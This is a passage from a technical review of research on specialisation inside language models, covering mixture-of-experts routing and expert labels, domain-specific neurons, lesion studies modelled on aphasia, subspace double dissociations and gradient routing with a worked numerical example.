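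Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, tracked the routing of every token in nine groups of text from chat, mathematics, medicine, code and Chinese sources. They used one set of documents to pick a group of experts for each kind of text, by a method explained below, and then checked where the tokens in new documents went. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the experts picked for one kind of text received 40 percent of its routing and, on average, 14 percent of the routing of the other kinds. In OLMoE the figures were 30 and 17 percent. In Qwen1.5-MoE, an older model, they were 27 and 23 percent, which is hardly any preference.

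The two groups disagree about facts, but less than it first appears. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which both groups studied, not all domains use the same experts when whole texts are measured, but they may at the last token of an exam question. The groups also compared different kinds of text, since code and Chinese prose differ from each other more than English questions about physics and law do. Both measures would have to be applied to the same texts to show how much of the difference in results comes from the choice of texts and how much from the choice of token.

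Routing can depend on who wrote a text as well as on its subject. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick took 60 models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics questions and measured which experts each solution used in three mixture-of-experts models. Solutions to the same question by two different writers had only about 60 percent of their most-used experts in common, no more than solutions to different questions by one writer. All of these texts were mathematical, so the result doesn't count against broad mathematical experts. But it means that a change in how often an expert is used could come from a change in style.

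### One operation or several unrelated ones?

Herbst and colleagues think that most experts specialise in narrow operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. They think people have been looking for specialities that are too broad, such as whole subjects.

Researchers automatically labelled hundreds of experts in three models. For each expert, they collected the 20 texts to which it made its largest contributions and the words it made more likely at those points. A language model wrote a one-sentence label from this material. A second language model then used the label to try to distinguish 10 texts on which the expert had been active from 10 on which it had not. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8.

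One expert in OLMoE completed chemical and biological word endings such as "-amine", and another promoted game terms in texts about role-playing games. One in Qwen3-30B-A3B responded to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. A few had broader specialities, including an OLMoE expert active mostly in patents and legal documents.

Herbst and colleagues also tested whether the labels predicted effects on the output. They chose 30 experts in OLMoE and used each label to generate 20 new sentences. For example, in "We need to address the elephant in the room", the expert should act on the second "the" and make "room" more likely. In most cases, the expert ranked first, or at least in the top eight, in its layer for direct contribution to the target word. When tested on sentences made for other experts, the router did not choose the expert in 80 percent of cases.

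This is better evidence of performance than routing counts, because it concerns an expert's effect on the output. But OLMoE routes each token to only eight experts, so being in the top eight is hardly stricter than being selected at all. The test also can't show that the expert does nothing else, because the expert's label determined which sentences were used.

Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in fine-grained tasks rather than broad domains. They grouped the model's vocabulary into clusters of related words, varying the number of clusters from 10 to 5,000, and measured how much the words each expert promoted differed from the average for its layer. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10.

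However, finer categories favour this conclusion, because merging two categories can hide a difference but can't create one. Suppose an expert promotes closing brackets and suppresses opening ones. It might look average if all punctuation were in one category, but separate categories would reveal the preference. The measured difference will therefore tend to grow as the categories get finer, whatever the experts do. Herbst and colleagues compared the scores with those of simulated experts that drew tokens at random, but that corrects for small samples, not for the effect of finer categories.

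Lasy and colleagues agree that the specialities are small but think that each expert has many unrelated ones, which they call superposed specialisation. Text contains far more fine-grained topics and patterns than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle several. They argue that dissimilar topics are better suited to sharing an expert, because they rarely occur together and so seldom interfere with each other. This differs from the usual assumption that similar topics go together, with anatomy and surgery both handled by a medical expert. They describe one expert that was used for both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs".

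They tested this on OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity down into thousands of features that each tend to have a recognisable meaning. For every expert in one late layer, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. A language model described each feature, and they sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had one coherent domain, all 20 features should fall into one cluster. If the features were a random assortment, the expected number of clusters would be:

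50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

The averages were 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE. Both are about a third of the way from chance to a single cluster, so the experts' features were more closely related than a random set but far from uniform.

Expecting a domain to fit in a single cluster is too strict. With 50 clusters for everything in the text, medicine might well occupy three or four, and a purely medical expert would then fail the test. Lasy and colleagues also assigned each feature to only one expert. If several experts were used for medicine, each would get only some of the medical features, and the rest of its 20 might be unrelated. Both choices could inflate the count, but they are unlikely to explain all of the difference between 1 and 11.

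The two groups' results conflict most directly on the labels. Lasy and colleagues produced labels by Herbst and colleagues' method but tested them under different conditions. They tested each label on 15 texts on which the router had chosen the expert and 85 on which it hadn't. The 15 were ordinary uses of the expert rather than its strongest ones. In this test, the labels' F1 scores were 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. For 19 percent of OLMoE's experts, the labels were so narrow that they scored zero.

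Much of the fall comes from the scoring. Lasy and colleagues point out that the label "always active" would score 0.67 with 10 active and 10 inactive texts, but only 0.26 with 15 active and 85 inactive. Still, 0.31 is barely above 0.26, and on OLMoE it is worse than the 0.34 they got by listing the 100 words most often sent to each expert.

Most of this conflict is about what to measure. An expert might make its largest contributions when closing LaTeX brackets but mostly make small contributions to something else. Herbst and colleagues' labels describe the first activity, and Lasy and colleagues tested how well those labels predict all of the expert's uses. The two groups also disagree on a factual question, whether one short description covers an expert's work, and here the evidence favours Lasy and colleagues. Their labels, which combine up to 45 features, scored 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and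 0.60 on OLMoE. Even these labels are far from reliable. In one version on gpt-oss-20b, predictions that an expert had been used were right 47 percent of the time.

Neither result shows that an expert performs unrelated computations. Lasy and colleagues' features describe the inputs that reach an expert, and the same operation can apply to inputs that seem to have nothing in common, such as closing a bracket in a computer program and in a recipe. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens by similar content or by the similar processing they need.

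### Specialised neurons in shared experts

Zhou and colleagues look inside the experts. An expert contains hundreds of neurons or more, and each neuron adds its own small piece to the layer's output. They score the importance of a neuron for a set of texts by combining the share g that the router gives its expert, the neuron's activity a, and the size of the output weights w that carry its contribution:

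I = ‖w‖ × √(Σ (g·a)²), summed over all tokens

For each of the nine kinds of text, the study selected the top 6.25 percent of neurons in every layer of six models. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, that is 6,144 of the 98,304 neurons in each layer. The study then repeated the selection with different documents. Each model's average overlap was between 58 and 74 percent for two selections from the same kind of text, and between 15 and 24 percent for selections from different kinds. Random selections would overlap by about 6 percent.

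To relate neurons to experts, the researchers used the neurons selected for exactly one of the nine kinds of text, or domains. They called an expert enriched for a domain if it held significantly more of that domain's exclusive neurons than expected from its overall count. Depending on the model, 13 to 23 percent of experts were enriched for a typical domain, and these held 66 to 83 percent of its exclusive neurons. The researchers followed the routing of these enriched experts on new documents.

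Since the importance score includes the router's share, the selected neurons might differ between domains only because the experts do. Zhou and colleagues tested this by assuming that an expert's neurons rank in the same order whatever the text. If an expert then supplied 100 selected neurons for medicine and 60 for code, all 60 would appear in both selections. Adding up the shared neurons across all experts gives the largest overlap two domains could have, given how many neurons each expert supplied. This maximum was between 29 and 49 percent on average. The actual overlap was much lower in every model, so different kinds of text depend on different neurons even within the same expert.

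The differences don't come only from vocabulary either. Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the 6 to 11 tokens that occurred in all the groups of text. The overlap between domains rose (from 24 to 48 percent in OLMoE), so common words account for some of what domains share. But the overlap within a domain rose too. The gap between the two stayed at 37 to 43 percentage points, which means the same word activated different neurons depending on the kind of text around it.

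The paper's domains are defined partly by format. Chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each appear twice among the nine groups, once as multiple-choice questions and once as ordinary text. Selections for the same subject or language overlapped by an average of only 35 percent when the format differed, compared with more than 60 percent when the format was also the same. A neuron important for medical text in both formats doesn't count as exclusive to either, so the exclusive neurons leave out some of those we have most reason to call medical.

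Zhou and colleagues also set the top 10 percent of neurons for multiple-choice chat questions to zero in Qwen3-30B-A3B, then tested the model on WinoGrande, a two-option test of common sense. Its score fell from 70 to 49 percent, about the level of guessing. When they instead removed the same number of neurons with low importance across all domains, it scored 72 percent. This result alone shows that the model's performance on the test depends on the selected neurons, but it doesn't show that the model uses them only for that kind of text.

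These findings suggest that much of the earlier debate was about whether to study whole experts or neurons. Each expert in a layer can be used for several kinds of text, so someone who looks only at whole experts may conclude that there are no specialists. The same layer can also contain groups of neurons that are clearly more important for one kind of text, concentrated in certain experts but mixed with other groups. The results also fit Saha and colleagues' argument that the part performing a computation need not match a component in the designers' diagram, although Zhou and colleagues still use individual neurons rather than subspaces as their units.

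However, an importance score doesn't show what a neuron computes. The neurons selected for medical text might supply medical facts, or they might handle long Latin words or the layout of a clinical report. Zhou and colleagues locate specialisation more precisely than the routing counts do, but their label "medical" still describes the texts rather than an operation the neurons perform.

### Pictures and words

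The division between images and text is sharper than the one between law and medicine. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (Marsili, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studied three models in which the same experts can process both image patches and text tokens. None of the models was trained to keep the two apart.

Many experts strongly favoured either images or text. In Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, text accounted for at most 5 percent of activity in 462 experts and about 60 to 65 percent in a second large group, so the preference for images was more extreme. Kimi-VL-A3B showed much less of a split, which Marsili and colleagues attribute to its smaller number of experts.

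They also asked what the hidden states shared with their nearest neighbours. For text, the best match was part of speech, such as noun or verb, rather than subject. For images, it was the dataset, such as medical scans, mathematical figures or satellite photographs, rather than colour or position. Datasets differ in texture and sharpness as well as subject, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the grouping reflects meaning. A test within one collection of photographs is more convincing. Among all pairs of 200 kinds of object, those closer in meaning tended to share more experts, even when they looked as different as a tabby cat and a golden retriever. The correlation between distance in meaning and expert overlap was −0.38, so distance in meaning accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in overlap between pairs.

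Specialisation by subject may therefore be easier to find in images than in text. This would help explain why studies of text disagree, since an expert that mainly handles nouns could look like a subject specialist when texts on one subject contain unusually many nouns.

Marsili and colleagues propose labelling experts without running any data through the model. They treat an expert's router weights as a hidden state and find the ten words they most resemble. If at least nine are medical, the expert counts as medical. In one layer of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, this gave 23 medical experts, 44 mathematical ones and 34 for satellite images. Each group was generally most active on data from its own subject, though the mathematical group matched mathematical text less well.

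These labels describe the inputs the router selects for each expert, so identical copies of one expert would get different labels if their router weights differed. The numbers are also suspiciously high. Unless some experts had two labels, three subjects would account for 101 of the layer's 128 experts, leaving only 27 for everything else a general-purpose model has to handle.

### What an expert's label can say

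A label for a group of experts is safest when it describes what was measured. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, good evidence shows that, on new documents, one group of experts received 40 percent of the routing for one kind of text and 14 percent for the others. Calling them "the medical experts" goes beyond this evidence, because it implies that they know medicine, that the model's medical knowledge is in them, and that they do little else.

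The last implication is the least likely to be true. Lasy and colleagues note that other researchers have found experts that respond to a particular language, and groups of experts whose removal stops a model from refusing requests. These results show that the experts take part in those tasks, but an expert often used for Spanish may still mostly process other inputs.

We also cannot assume that an ability is confined to the experts named after it. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 38 percent of the neurons selected as important for a typical domain were exclusive to it, and the domain's enriched experts held about 83 percent of those. So only about a third of the domain's important neurons were both exclusive to it and in its enriched experts. Deleting those experts to remove dangerous medical knowledge, for example, could leave much of it behind and damage other abilities.

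More specific labels can be more informative. If Herbst and colleagues' tests hold up for a particular expert, it is fair to say that it promotes closing brackets inside LaTeX formatting. Someone can check this claim by changing the expert's output and seeing how the model's next word changes. The claim doesn't establish whether the model needs the expert for this, and the expert may have other jobs. Stronger claims may hold for experts trained for assigned roles, like Cao and colleagues' legal and biomedical ones, but those claims need the same kinds of test.

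A label for an expert should also state which saved version of the model it describes. Zhou and colleagues compared successive saved versions of OLMoE during its main training and found that the ranking of experts by importance was very stable, with a typical correlation of 0.99. The ranking of neurons changed more, with a correlation of 0.94 from one version to the next and only 0.34 between the first and the last. An expert could thus keep its importance ranking while the neurons that matter inside it changed. The neuron rankings settled later, and typically changed very little after the first round of fine-tuning. A label based on an early version could therefore become wrong without any obvious change in the routing.

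## Do separate functions arise in networks that were not divided into modules?

Csordás and colleagues' network learned a separate adder for each of two sums, although nobody had divided it that way. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* cites two other cases in which training alone produced specialisation. Yang and colleagues (2019) trained simple recurrent networks on many short tasks used to study cognition, and groups of neurons formed, each active in only one task. Dobs and colleagues (2022) trained an image network to recognise both faces and objects, and it developed a separate subnetwork for each.

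### Four kinds of task in six language models

In that paper, Han and colleagues looked for similar divisions in large language models. Neuroscientists report that different networks of brain regions support language, formal reasoning (mathematics, logic and computer code), reasoning about physical objects and reasoning about other people's minds. Han and colleagues chose 46 tasks from these four domains: 8 for language, 20 for formal reasoning, and 9 each for physical and social reasoning. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion weights, none of which was a mixture-of-experts model.

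Each task consists of pairs of similar problems with different answers. For example, "132 − 129 =" goes with "130 − 129 =", and a flashlight pointed at charcoal, which absorbs the light, goes with one pointed at a steel blade, which reflects it. Activation patching could identify the neurons that carry the difference, but each model has 1.3 to 2.5 million neurons in its feed-forward layers, and patching them one by one would take far too long. Han and colleagues used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every patch at once:

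attribution = (z_original − z_alternative) × slope

Here z is the neuron's activity on each version of the problem, and the slope is how much the model's preference for the right answer changes per unit of that activity. If a neuron's activity is 3 on the original and 1 on the alternative, and its slope is 0.2, its score is 0.4. A neuron whose activity goes from 9 to 1 but whose slope is zero has a score of 0, because it responds to the change in the problem but doesn't affect the answer.

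The researchers listed the top 0.1 percent of neurons for each task. They then measured the overlap between each pair of lists by dividing the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9 percent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains. When they grouped the tasks by overlap alone, the groups closely matched the four domains.

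As a share of each task's list of neurons, the overlap was about 23 percent for two tasks in the same domain and about 6 percent for two tasks in different domains. Random lists would overlap by only 0.1 percent. So even tasks from different domains shared far more neurons than chance would produce, but tasks from the same domain still used mostly different ones.

### What the ablations changed

Attribution patching only estimates a neuron's effect, so Han and colleagues also ablated the neurons. They took the top neurons for one task and tested the model on a different task, giving those neurons the activity they would have had on the alternative version of each problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they weren't. The results for each domain, in percentage points, were:

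| Domain | Its own neurons ablated: loss on its other tasks | Its own neurons ablated: loss in other domains | Other domains' neurons ablated: loss in this domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

This is a clear double dissociation between language and the other domains. The evidence for a separate set of social neurons is much weaker, because neither comparison for the social domain was statistically significant.

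The size of the losses is a poor guide to how much the models need these neurons. The replacement activity comes from a problem with a different answer, so it pushes the model towards a mistake as well as removing information. In one model, Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues also replaced the activity with its average. The loss within language fell from 19.6 points to 6.2, and the loss within physical reasoning fell from 14.9 to 1.8. The losses were still larger within domains than across them, so the neurons seem to be specialised. But the model could do most of its physical reasoning without the specific information they normally carry.

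The separation also depends on how many neurons count as important. With the top 5 percent instead of the top 0.1 percent, the overlap was 14.1 percent within domains and 10.2 percent across them. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating the top 5 percent lowered performance by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points in other domains. The most influential neurons are therefore fairly specialised, but the much larger group ranked below them is less so.

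### Controls for ability and wording

Physics problems mention objects and materials, while problems about people mention feelings. A model might use different neurons for them just because the words differ. Han and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, an early model with only 124 million weights, which can do the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks. They counted a pair as correct only if the model preferred the right answer to both versions of the problem, so guessing would score 25 percent. GPT-2 got 77 percent of the language pairs right but only 3 to 9 percent in each reasoning domain, because it usually preferred the same answer to both versions.

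GPT-2's important neurons separated language from everything else but hardly separated the three kinds of reasoning. This is good evidence that the tasks and method don't produce all four groups by themselves, but weaker evidence that the groups reflect reasoning, because GPT-2 mostly failed to respond to the change between the two versions. It may therefore also have lacked simpler associations, such as one between steel and reflection, that could be enough for a larger model to answer correctly.

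For the other control, Han and colleagues measured the similarity of the prompts in four ways, from counting shared words to comparing numerical summaries of whole sentences. They grouped the tasks by each measure and by neuron overlap, then scored how well the groups matched the four domains, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for chance. Neuron overlap scored 0.78, and the best measure of wording scored 0.39. Belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after they allowed for each measure. The effect was smallest when they allowed for the meaning of whole sentences, so meaning probably explains only part of the grouping.

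Neither control fully accounts for the effect of format. Seven of the nine physical tasks share a layout of two solved examples followed by a new case, and Han and colleagues scored each neuron at the last position before the answer. Zhou and colleagues found that format strongly affects which neurons matter. Three of the social tasks also give two solved examples, so comparing them with the physical tasks would help show how much of the overlap comes from the layout. Closely related tasks may also raise the overlap within a domain. Formal reasoning, for example, includes the same kinds of sums written in digits and in words.

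Han and colleagues suggest that specialisation prevents interference. If two computations share neurons, their signals can interfere with each other, and learning one can disrupt the other. Their experiments don't test whether this is why specialisation emerges. Neuroscientists have also proposed that specialisation saves the brain energy, because fewer neurons need to be active at once. Training a language model doesn't penalise active neurons, so saving energy can't be necessary for specialisation to emerge.

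### Circuits for grammar and for reasoning

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, got a less clear-cut result. They distinguished formal tasks, which require getting the form of language right, from functional tasks, which require using language for something else, such as recalling a fact or tracking objects. They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion weights, using five tasks of each kind. One formal task was to choose "are" after "The keys on the cabinet", and one functional task was to name the capital of France.

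For each task, they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections that is sufficient for the task. They gave everything outside the circuit its activity from an altered problem and measured how much of the model's performance remained:

F = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀)

Here m is the whole model's score, m₀ is its score when all the activity comes from the altered problem, and m_C is the circuit's score. They made each circuit just large enough for F to reach 0.85. The average circuit size ranged from 0.7 to 3 percent of the model's connections, depending on the task.

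The circuits for formal tasks overlapped little, though they should have overlapped heavily if the models had one general system for grammar. By the measure that Han and colleagues later used, the typical overlap was 15 percent between two formal tasks, 11 percent between two functional tasks, and 11 percent between a formal and a functional task. Hanna and colleagues also ran each circuit on the other tasks. The typical F was 0.11 when both tasks were formal and 0.14 when both were functional, but only 0.01 or 0.05 when a circuit for one kind of task was run on the other kind. This is some evidence for a division between formal and functional tasks, but a circuit that recovers 11 percent of the performance on another grammar task is hardly a general grammar module.

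The two groups' findings are closer than their conclusions suggest. Han and colleagues selected a few very influential neurons, while Hanna and colleagues selected enough of the model to do the task. When Han and colleagues widened their lists to the top 5 percent of neurons, the overlap within domains was only 1.4 times the overlap across them. Hanna and colleagues' formal circuits also overlapped with each other about 1.4 times as much as they did with functional circuits. The match may be a coincidence, since Han and colleagues counted neurons, while Hanna and colleagues counted connections in smaller models. Still, both results suggest that the specialised neurons are a small part of what a model needs to do a task.

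### Lesions that imitate aphasia

Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and leave out much of the grammar, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often make little sense. In 2026, three groups damaged parts of language models to try to produce similar problems.

In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared OLMoE with OLMo, a similar model without experts. They trained copies of both models on transcripts of patients with each kind of aphasia, then ranked the parts (whole experts in OLMoE, groups of feed-forward neurons in OLMo) by how strongly they were involved in that training. They damaged up to 2 percent of the parts, or about 20 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts, by overwriting their weights with random numbers. They then scored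 the damaged models on the clinical test questions that can be asked in text.

Damage to the top-ranked parts lowered the total score more than random damage of the same size. In OLMo, the Broca and Wernicke lesions led to similar scores. In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesion lowered the score more than the Broca lesion did. Wang, Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that functions are easier to separate in a model with experts. But a difference in total score isn't a double dissociation, and it could mean that one lesion was more severe.

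The ranking may also have favoured experts that received more tokens, because it added up each expert's involvement over the whole of training. Random lesions would then hit seldom-used experts more often than targeted ones would. This could explain some of the difference between targeted and random damage, even if neither set of experts had a special role in aphasia.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes lesions to attention heads in 11 models. The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts from patients and healthy speakers, and on garbled model output so that it wouldn't classify ordinary model failures as aphasia. They asked each model to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They switched off heads until the classifier gave the answer a probability above 0.5 of showing the chosen type of aphasia,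 and restored any heads that weren't needed for this. In seven of the models, the search succeeded in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and target.

The same researchers also steered undamaged models by adding a direction to their activity. The direction was the average activity on patients' transcripts minus the average on healthy speakers' transcripts. They concluded that language functions are "densely entangled", because the sets of heads for different types of aphasia overlapped and the steering directions were similar.

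Some of this similarity follows from how they built the directions. Suppose one number represents general impairment and another the difference between the two types. Broca's aphasia might then have the direction (3, 1) and Wernicke's (3, −1). The standard measure of their similarity is 0.8 out of a possible 1, even though they have opposite values for the only number that distinguishes the two types. Similarly, a head whose loss damages speech in general could appear in the lesions for both. The overlap is good evidence that these heads don't each belong to one type of aphasia, but it doesn't rule out separate functions elsewhere in the model.

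In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) worked through the layers of five models with about a billion weights each, rather than searching for lesions that matched a diagnosis. Each time, they set between a quarter and all of the weights in one table to zero. Each layer has seven tables, four in the attention mechanism and three in the feed-forward network. They used another language model to check 112,426 of the resulting outputs for symptoms of aphasia.

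Designers clearly separate attention from the feed-forward network, but damage to either had largely similar effects. At least one symptom appeared in 56.8 percent of outputs after damage to attention and 59.4 percent after damage to the feed-forward network. The mix of symptoms differed slightly but reliably. Feed-forward damage more often produced vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while attention damage had relatively more effect on fluency and word forms.

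The damaged models also didn't resemble patients closely. Repetitive loops appeared in 43.4 percent of the models' outputs and 10.9 percent of the texts from patients and healthy speakers. The models may have looped more because they always chose the most likely next word. In a smaller set that experts had checked, 50 of 306 human texts matched the pattern of a classical type of aphasia, and none of the 255 model texts did. Roll and colleagues accept that some lesions resemble one type more than another, but argue that matching models to broad types hides large differences in symptoms.

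As in the debate about experts, the size of the parts explains much of the apparent conflict between these studies and Han and colleagues' results. Han and colleagues selected individual neurons from all the layers by their effect on a task. A much larger part can contain such specialised neurons and still produce mixed symptoms when it is damaged.

### Functions that share every neuron

Specialised functions may exist even when single neurons aren't specialised. Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks with 256 neurons on 11 of the tasks that Yang and colleagues had used. They used two activation functions, the rules that turn a neuron's total input into its activity. Softplus gives values above zero with no upper limit, and tanh gives values between −1 and 1.

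Yang and colleagues had measured how much a neuron's activity varied during each of two tasks, V_A and V_B, and compared them:

(V_A − V_B) / (V_A + V_B)

A neuron scores 1 if it varies only during task A, −1 if it varies only during task B, and 0 if it varies equally in both. Saha and colleagues compared a task that required responding in the opposite direction to a signal with one that required reporting the stronger of two signals. In softplus networks, 74 percent of neurons scored above 0.5 or below −0.5, meaning they varied at least three times as much in one task as in the other. In tanh networks, only 30 percent did. Yang and colleagues had concluded from similar results that tanh networks lack modular structure.

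Two neurons are enough to show why this might be wrong. Suppose that task A needs a signal a, task B needs a signal b, and both neurons carry a mixture:

n₁ = 0.8a − 0.6b

n₂ = 0.6a + 0.8b

This is a rotation of the two signals, and later parts of the network can undo it:

a = 0.8n₁ + 0.6n₂

b = −0.6n₁ + 0.8n₂

If a is 10 and b is 5, the neurons' activities are 5 and 10. The table shows the signals the rest of the network would recover after different ablations.

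| What is removed | n₁ | n₂ | Recovered a | Recovered b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Neuron 1 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Neuron 2 | 5 | 0 | 4 | −3 |
| The direction for a | −3 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| The direction for b | 8 | 6 | 10 | 0 |

Removing either neuron corrupts both signals, so lesions to single neurons would not reveal that the two functions are completely separable. Removing a direction changes the activity of both neurons, but it deletes one signal and leaves the other unchanged.

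A rotation works here because the two directions are at right angles. If they met at a narrower angle, no rotation could line them both up with separate axes. A general linear map could, because it can also stretch and skew the activity.

Saha and colleagues looked for such directions in their networks, removed one task's subspace at every time step and tested both tasks. Their double-dissociation index takes the smaller of the two intended losses in accuracy and subtracts the larger of the two unintended ones:

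DDI = min(intended losses) − max(unintended losses), or 0 if this is negative

For example, suppose that removing subspace A costs task A 60 points and task B 10 points, while removing subspace B costs task B 50 points and task A 5 points. The index is then 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. The results for the two kinds of network were:

| What is removed | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
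| Subspaces found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces found by a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, ablating the neurons that seemed most specialised produced no double dissociation. Searching for better groups of neurons raised the index only to 0.08. A clear double dissociation appeared only when Saha and colleagues allowed each part to be a mixture of neurons.

### Can the search create the separation?

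A method that tries many ways of dividing up a network's activity might find a division that means nothing. Saha and colleagues trained each map so that one subspace would contain enough information for task A and the other enough for task B. During training, they kept whichever version did best on a rough measure of dissociation. The 0.47 for tanh networks is the best result across all the settings they tried for the general linear map. More flexible maps also had an advantage, because each search started from the result of a more restricted one and could keep it if nothing scored better. Some of the rise from 0.00 to 0.47 may therefore come from the search.

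Several checks suggest that the method did not create most of the separation it found. The final scores come from new trials with the subspaces removed from the running network, so a map that only fitted the training data would have scored poorly. The method also found almost no separation where little was expected. In tanh networks, the best index was 0.000 when one task included all the work of the other, and 0.002 when two tasks shared their main computation.

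Saha and colleagues also trained ten networks to report either the motion or the colour of a stimulus that contained both. The learned maps had an average index of 0.26, compared with about 0.001 for random maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts and 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled answers. The flexibility of the maps was therefore not enough on its own to produce the result.

These networks also show that activity can carry information about a task without the network relying on it. An older method found a single direction that predicted the strength of the motion well, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Removing the larger motion subspace cut accuracy on motion from 87 to 51 percent, about the level of guessing, but accuracy on colour only to 84 percent. Removing everything outside the motion and colour subspaces cut accuracy to about 72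 percent on both tasks, so the network also depended on activity that didn't belong to either function alone.

The evidence from larger models is weaker. Saha and colleagues separated content from artistic style in image models, and syntax (sentence structure) from meaning in language models. They tested the subspaces by retrieval, checking, for example, whether sentences close together in the syntax subspace had the same structure. When they divided up the neurons of the larger GPT-2 XL, the syntax part did no better than the meaning part at this task. When they used a general linear map instead, the syntax part did much better. But they never removed a subspace from these models to see which ability suffered. Like a probe, the retrieval test shows that the information is separable, not that the models compute syntax and meaning separately.

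This doesn't conflict with Han and colleagues' finding that language models have specialised neurons. Han and colleagues separated language from reasoning but counted both syntax and word meaning as language. A model could have neurons that mainly serve language but mix syntax and meaning.

### Where the boundaries fall

A network can develop specialised functions without being divided into modules by its designers. Han and colleagues' ablations are good evidence of this in large models, at least for language and formal reasoning, and Saha and colleagues' are good evidence in small ones. The boundaries between these functions may have little to do with the architecture. In Han and colleagues' models, the important neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, with language neurons also common in the early ones. Deleting one of those middle or late layers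 would probably damage several abilities and leave neurons for each of them in other layers. In the tanh networks, the boundary between two tasks runs through the activity of individual neurons.

Specialised parts can also form in a network that designers have divided into modules, so checking the labelled modules one at a time could miss parts that the designers didn't plan.

Researchers also have to label the parts they discover, and their labels can be as misleading as a designer's. Han and colleagues named their "physical reasoning" neurons after the tasks used to find them. The name has some support, because ablating neurons chosen for one physical task also affected performance on others. But the ablations don't show whether those neurons compute what will happen to an object or only link materials such as charcoal and steel with their usual properties. A problem in which the usual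 property gives the wrong answer, such as whether a soot-covered steel blade will reflect light, could help distinguish these possibilities.

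## Can training make a part keep to its label?

The specialised neurons that Han and colleagues found were scattered through several layers of each model, in places nobody had chosen. An engineer who wants to switch a function off needs it in a known place. Some of the training methods described earlier help with this, but each has a limitation. Training a module on correct outputs works only if someone can supply them. Narrow connections and scarce neurons can push modules into different jobs, but they don't determine which module takes which job. A penalty on the information that two groups of neurons share doesn't determine this either, because it treats both groups alike.

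A more direct approach is to control which weights each training example can change.

### One masked update

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simple way to do this. Each training step normally has a forward pass, in which the network computes its answer, and a backward pass, which works out how each weight affected the loss. The results of the backward pass, called gradients, determine how much each weight changes. Gradient routing leaves the forward pass unchanged but blocks some of the gradients, depending on the example.

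For a unit with activity h, the method uses a mask m and replaces h with:

h′ = m · h + (1 − m) · stop(h)

Here stop(h) has the same value as h, but training treats it as a constant. The unit's activity is therefore the same whether m is 1 or 0, but the example can change the weights that produce that activity only if m is 1.

A hypothetical network has two units, one for general knowledge and one labelled "biology". Each multiplies the input x by its own weight, and the output is the sum, y = w₁x + w₂x. Both weights start at 0.5. A biology example has x = 2 and a correct answer of 4.

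1. Forward pass: each unit contributes 1, so the output is 2.
2. Loss: half the squared error is (2 − 4)²/2 = 2.
3. Backward pass: the gradient for each weight is (2 − 4) × 2 = −4.
4. Mask: the general unit has a mask of 0 and the biology unit a mask of 1, so the gradients become 0 and −4.
5. Update: training subtracts a tenth of each gradient. The general weight stays at 0.5 and the biology weight rises to 0.9.

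The output is now 2.8, which is closer to 4. If the engineer deletes the biology unit, the general unit alone gives 1, as it would have before the update. Without the mask, both weights would have risen to 0.9, and the general unit alone would give 1.8.

### Digits, California and viruses

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a network that compresses a picture of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and then reconstructs the picture. Digits 0 to 4 could train only the first 16 numbers, and digits 5 to 9 only the last 16. They then trained a new decoder to reconstruct the pictures from the second half alone. It reconstructed 5 to 9 well but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This is strong evidence that the second half encoded only 5 to 9, because a network trained on just one of these sets can usually encode the other well. A penalty on large values in the encoding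 also helped produce the split.

In a language model, Cloud and colleagues routed only the predictions of the word "California" to a single number in the model's activity. After training, the words most closely tied to that number also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". They call this absorption. Once a part has features that help with some examples, it also reduces the errors on related ones, so the rest of the network has less to learn from them. Absorption is useful when the data is incompletely labelled, but it also means that the label "California" is too narrow for what the part does.

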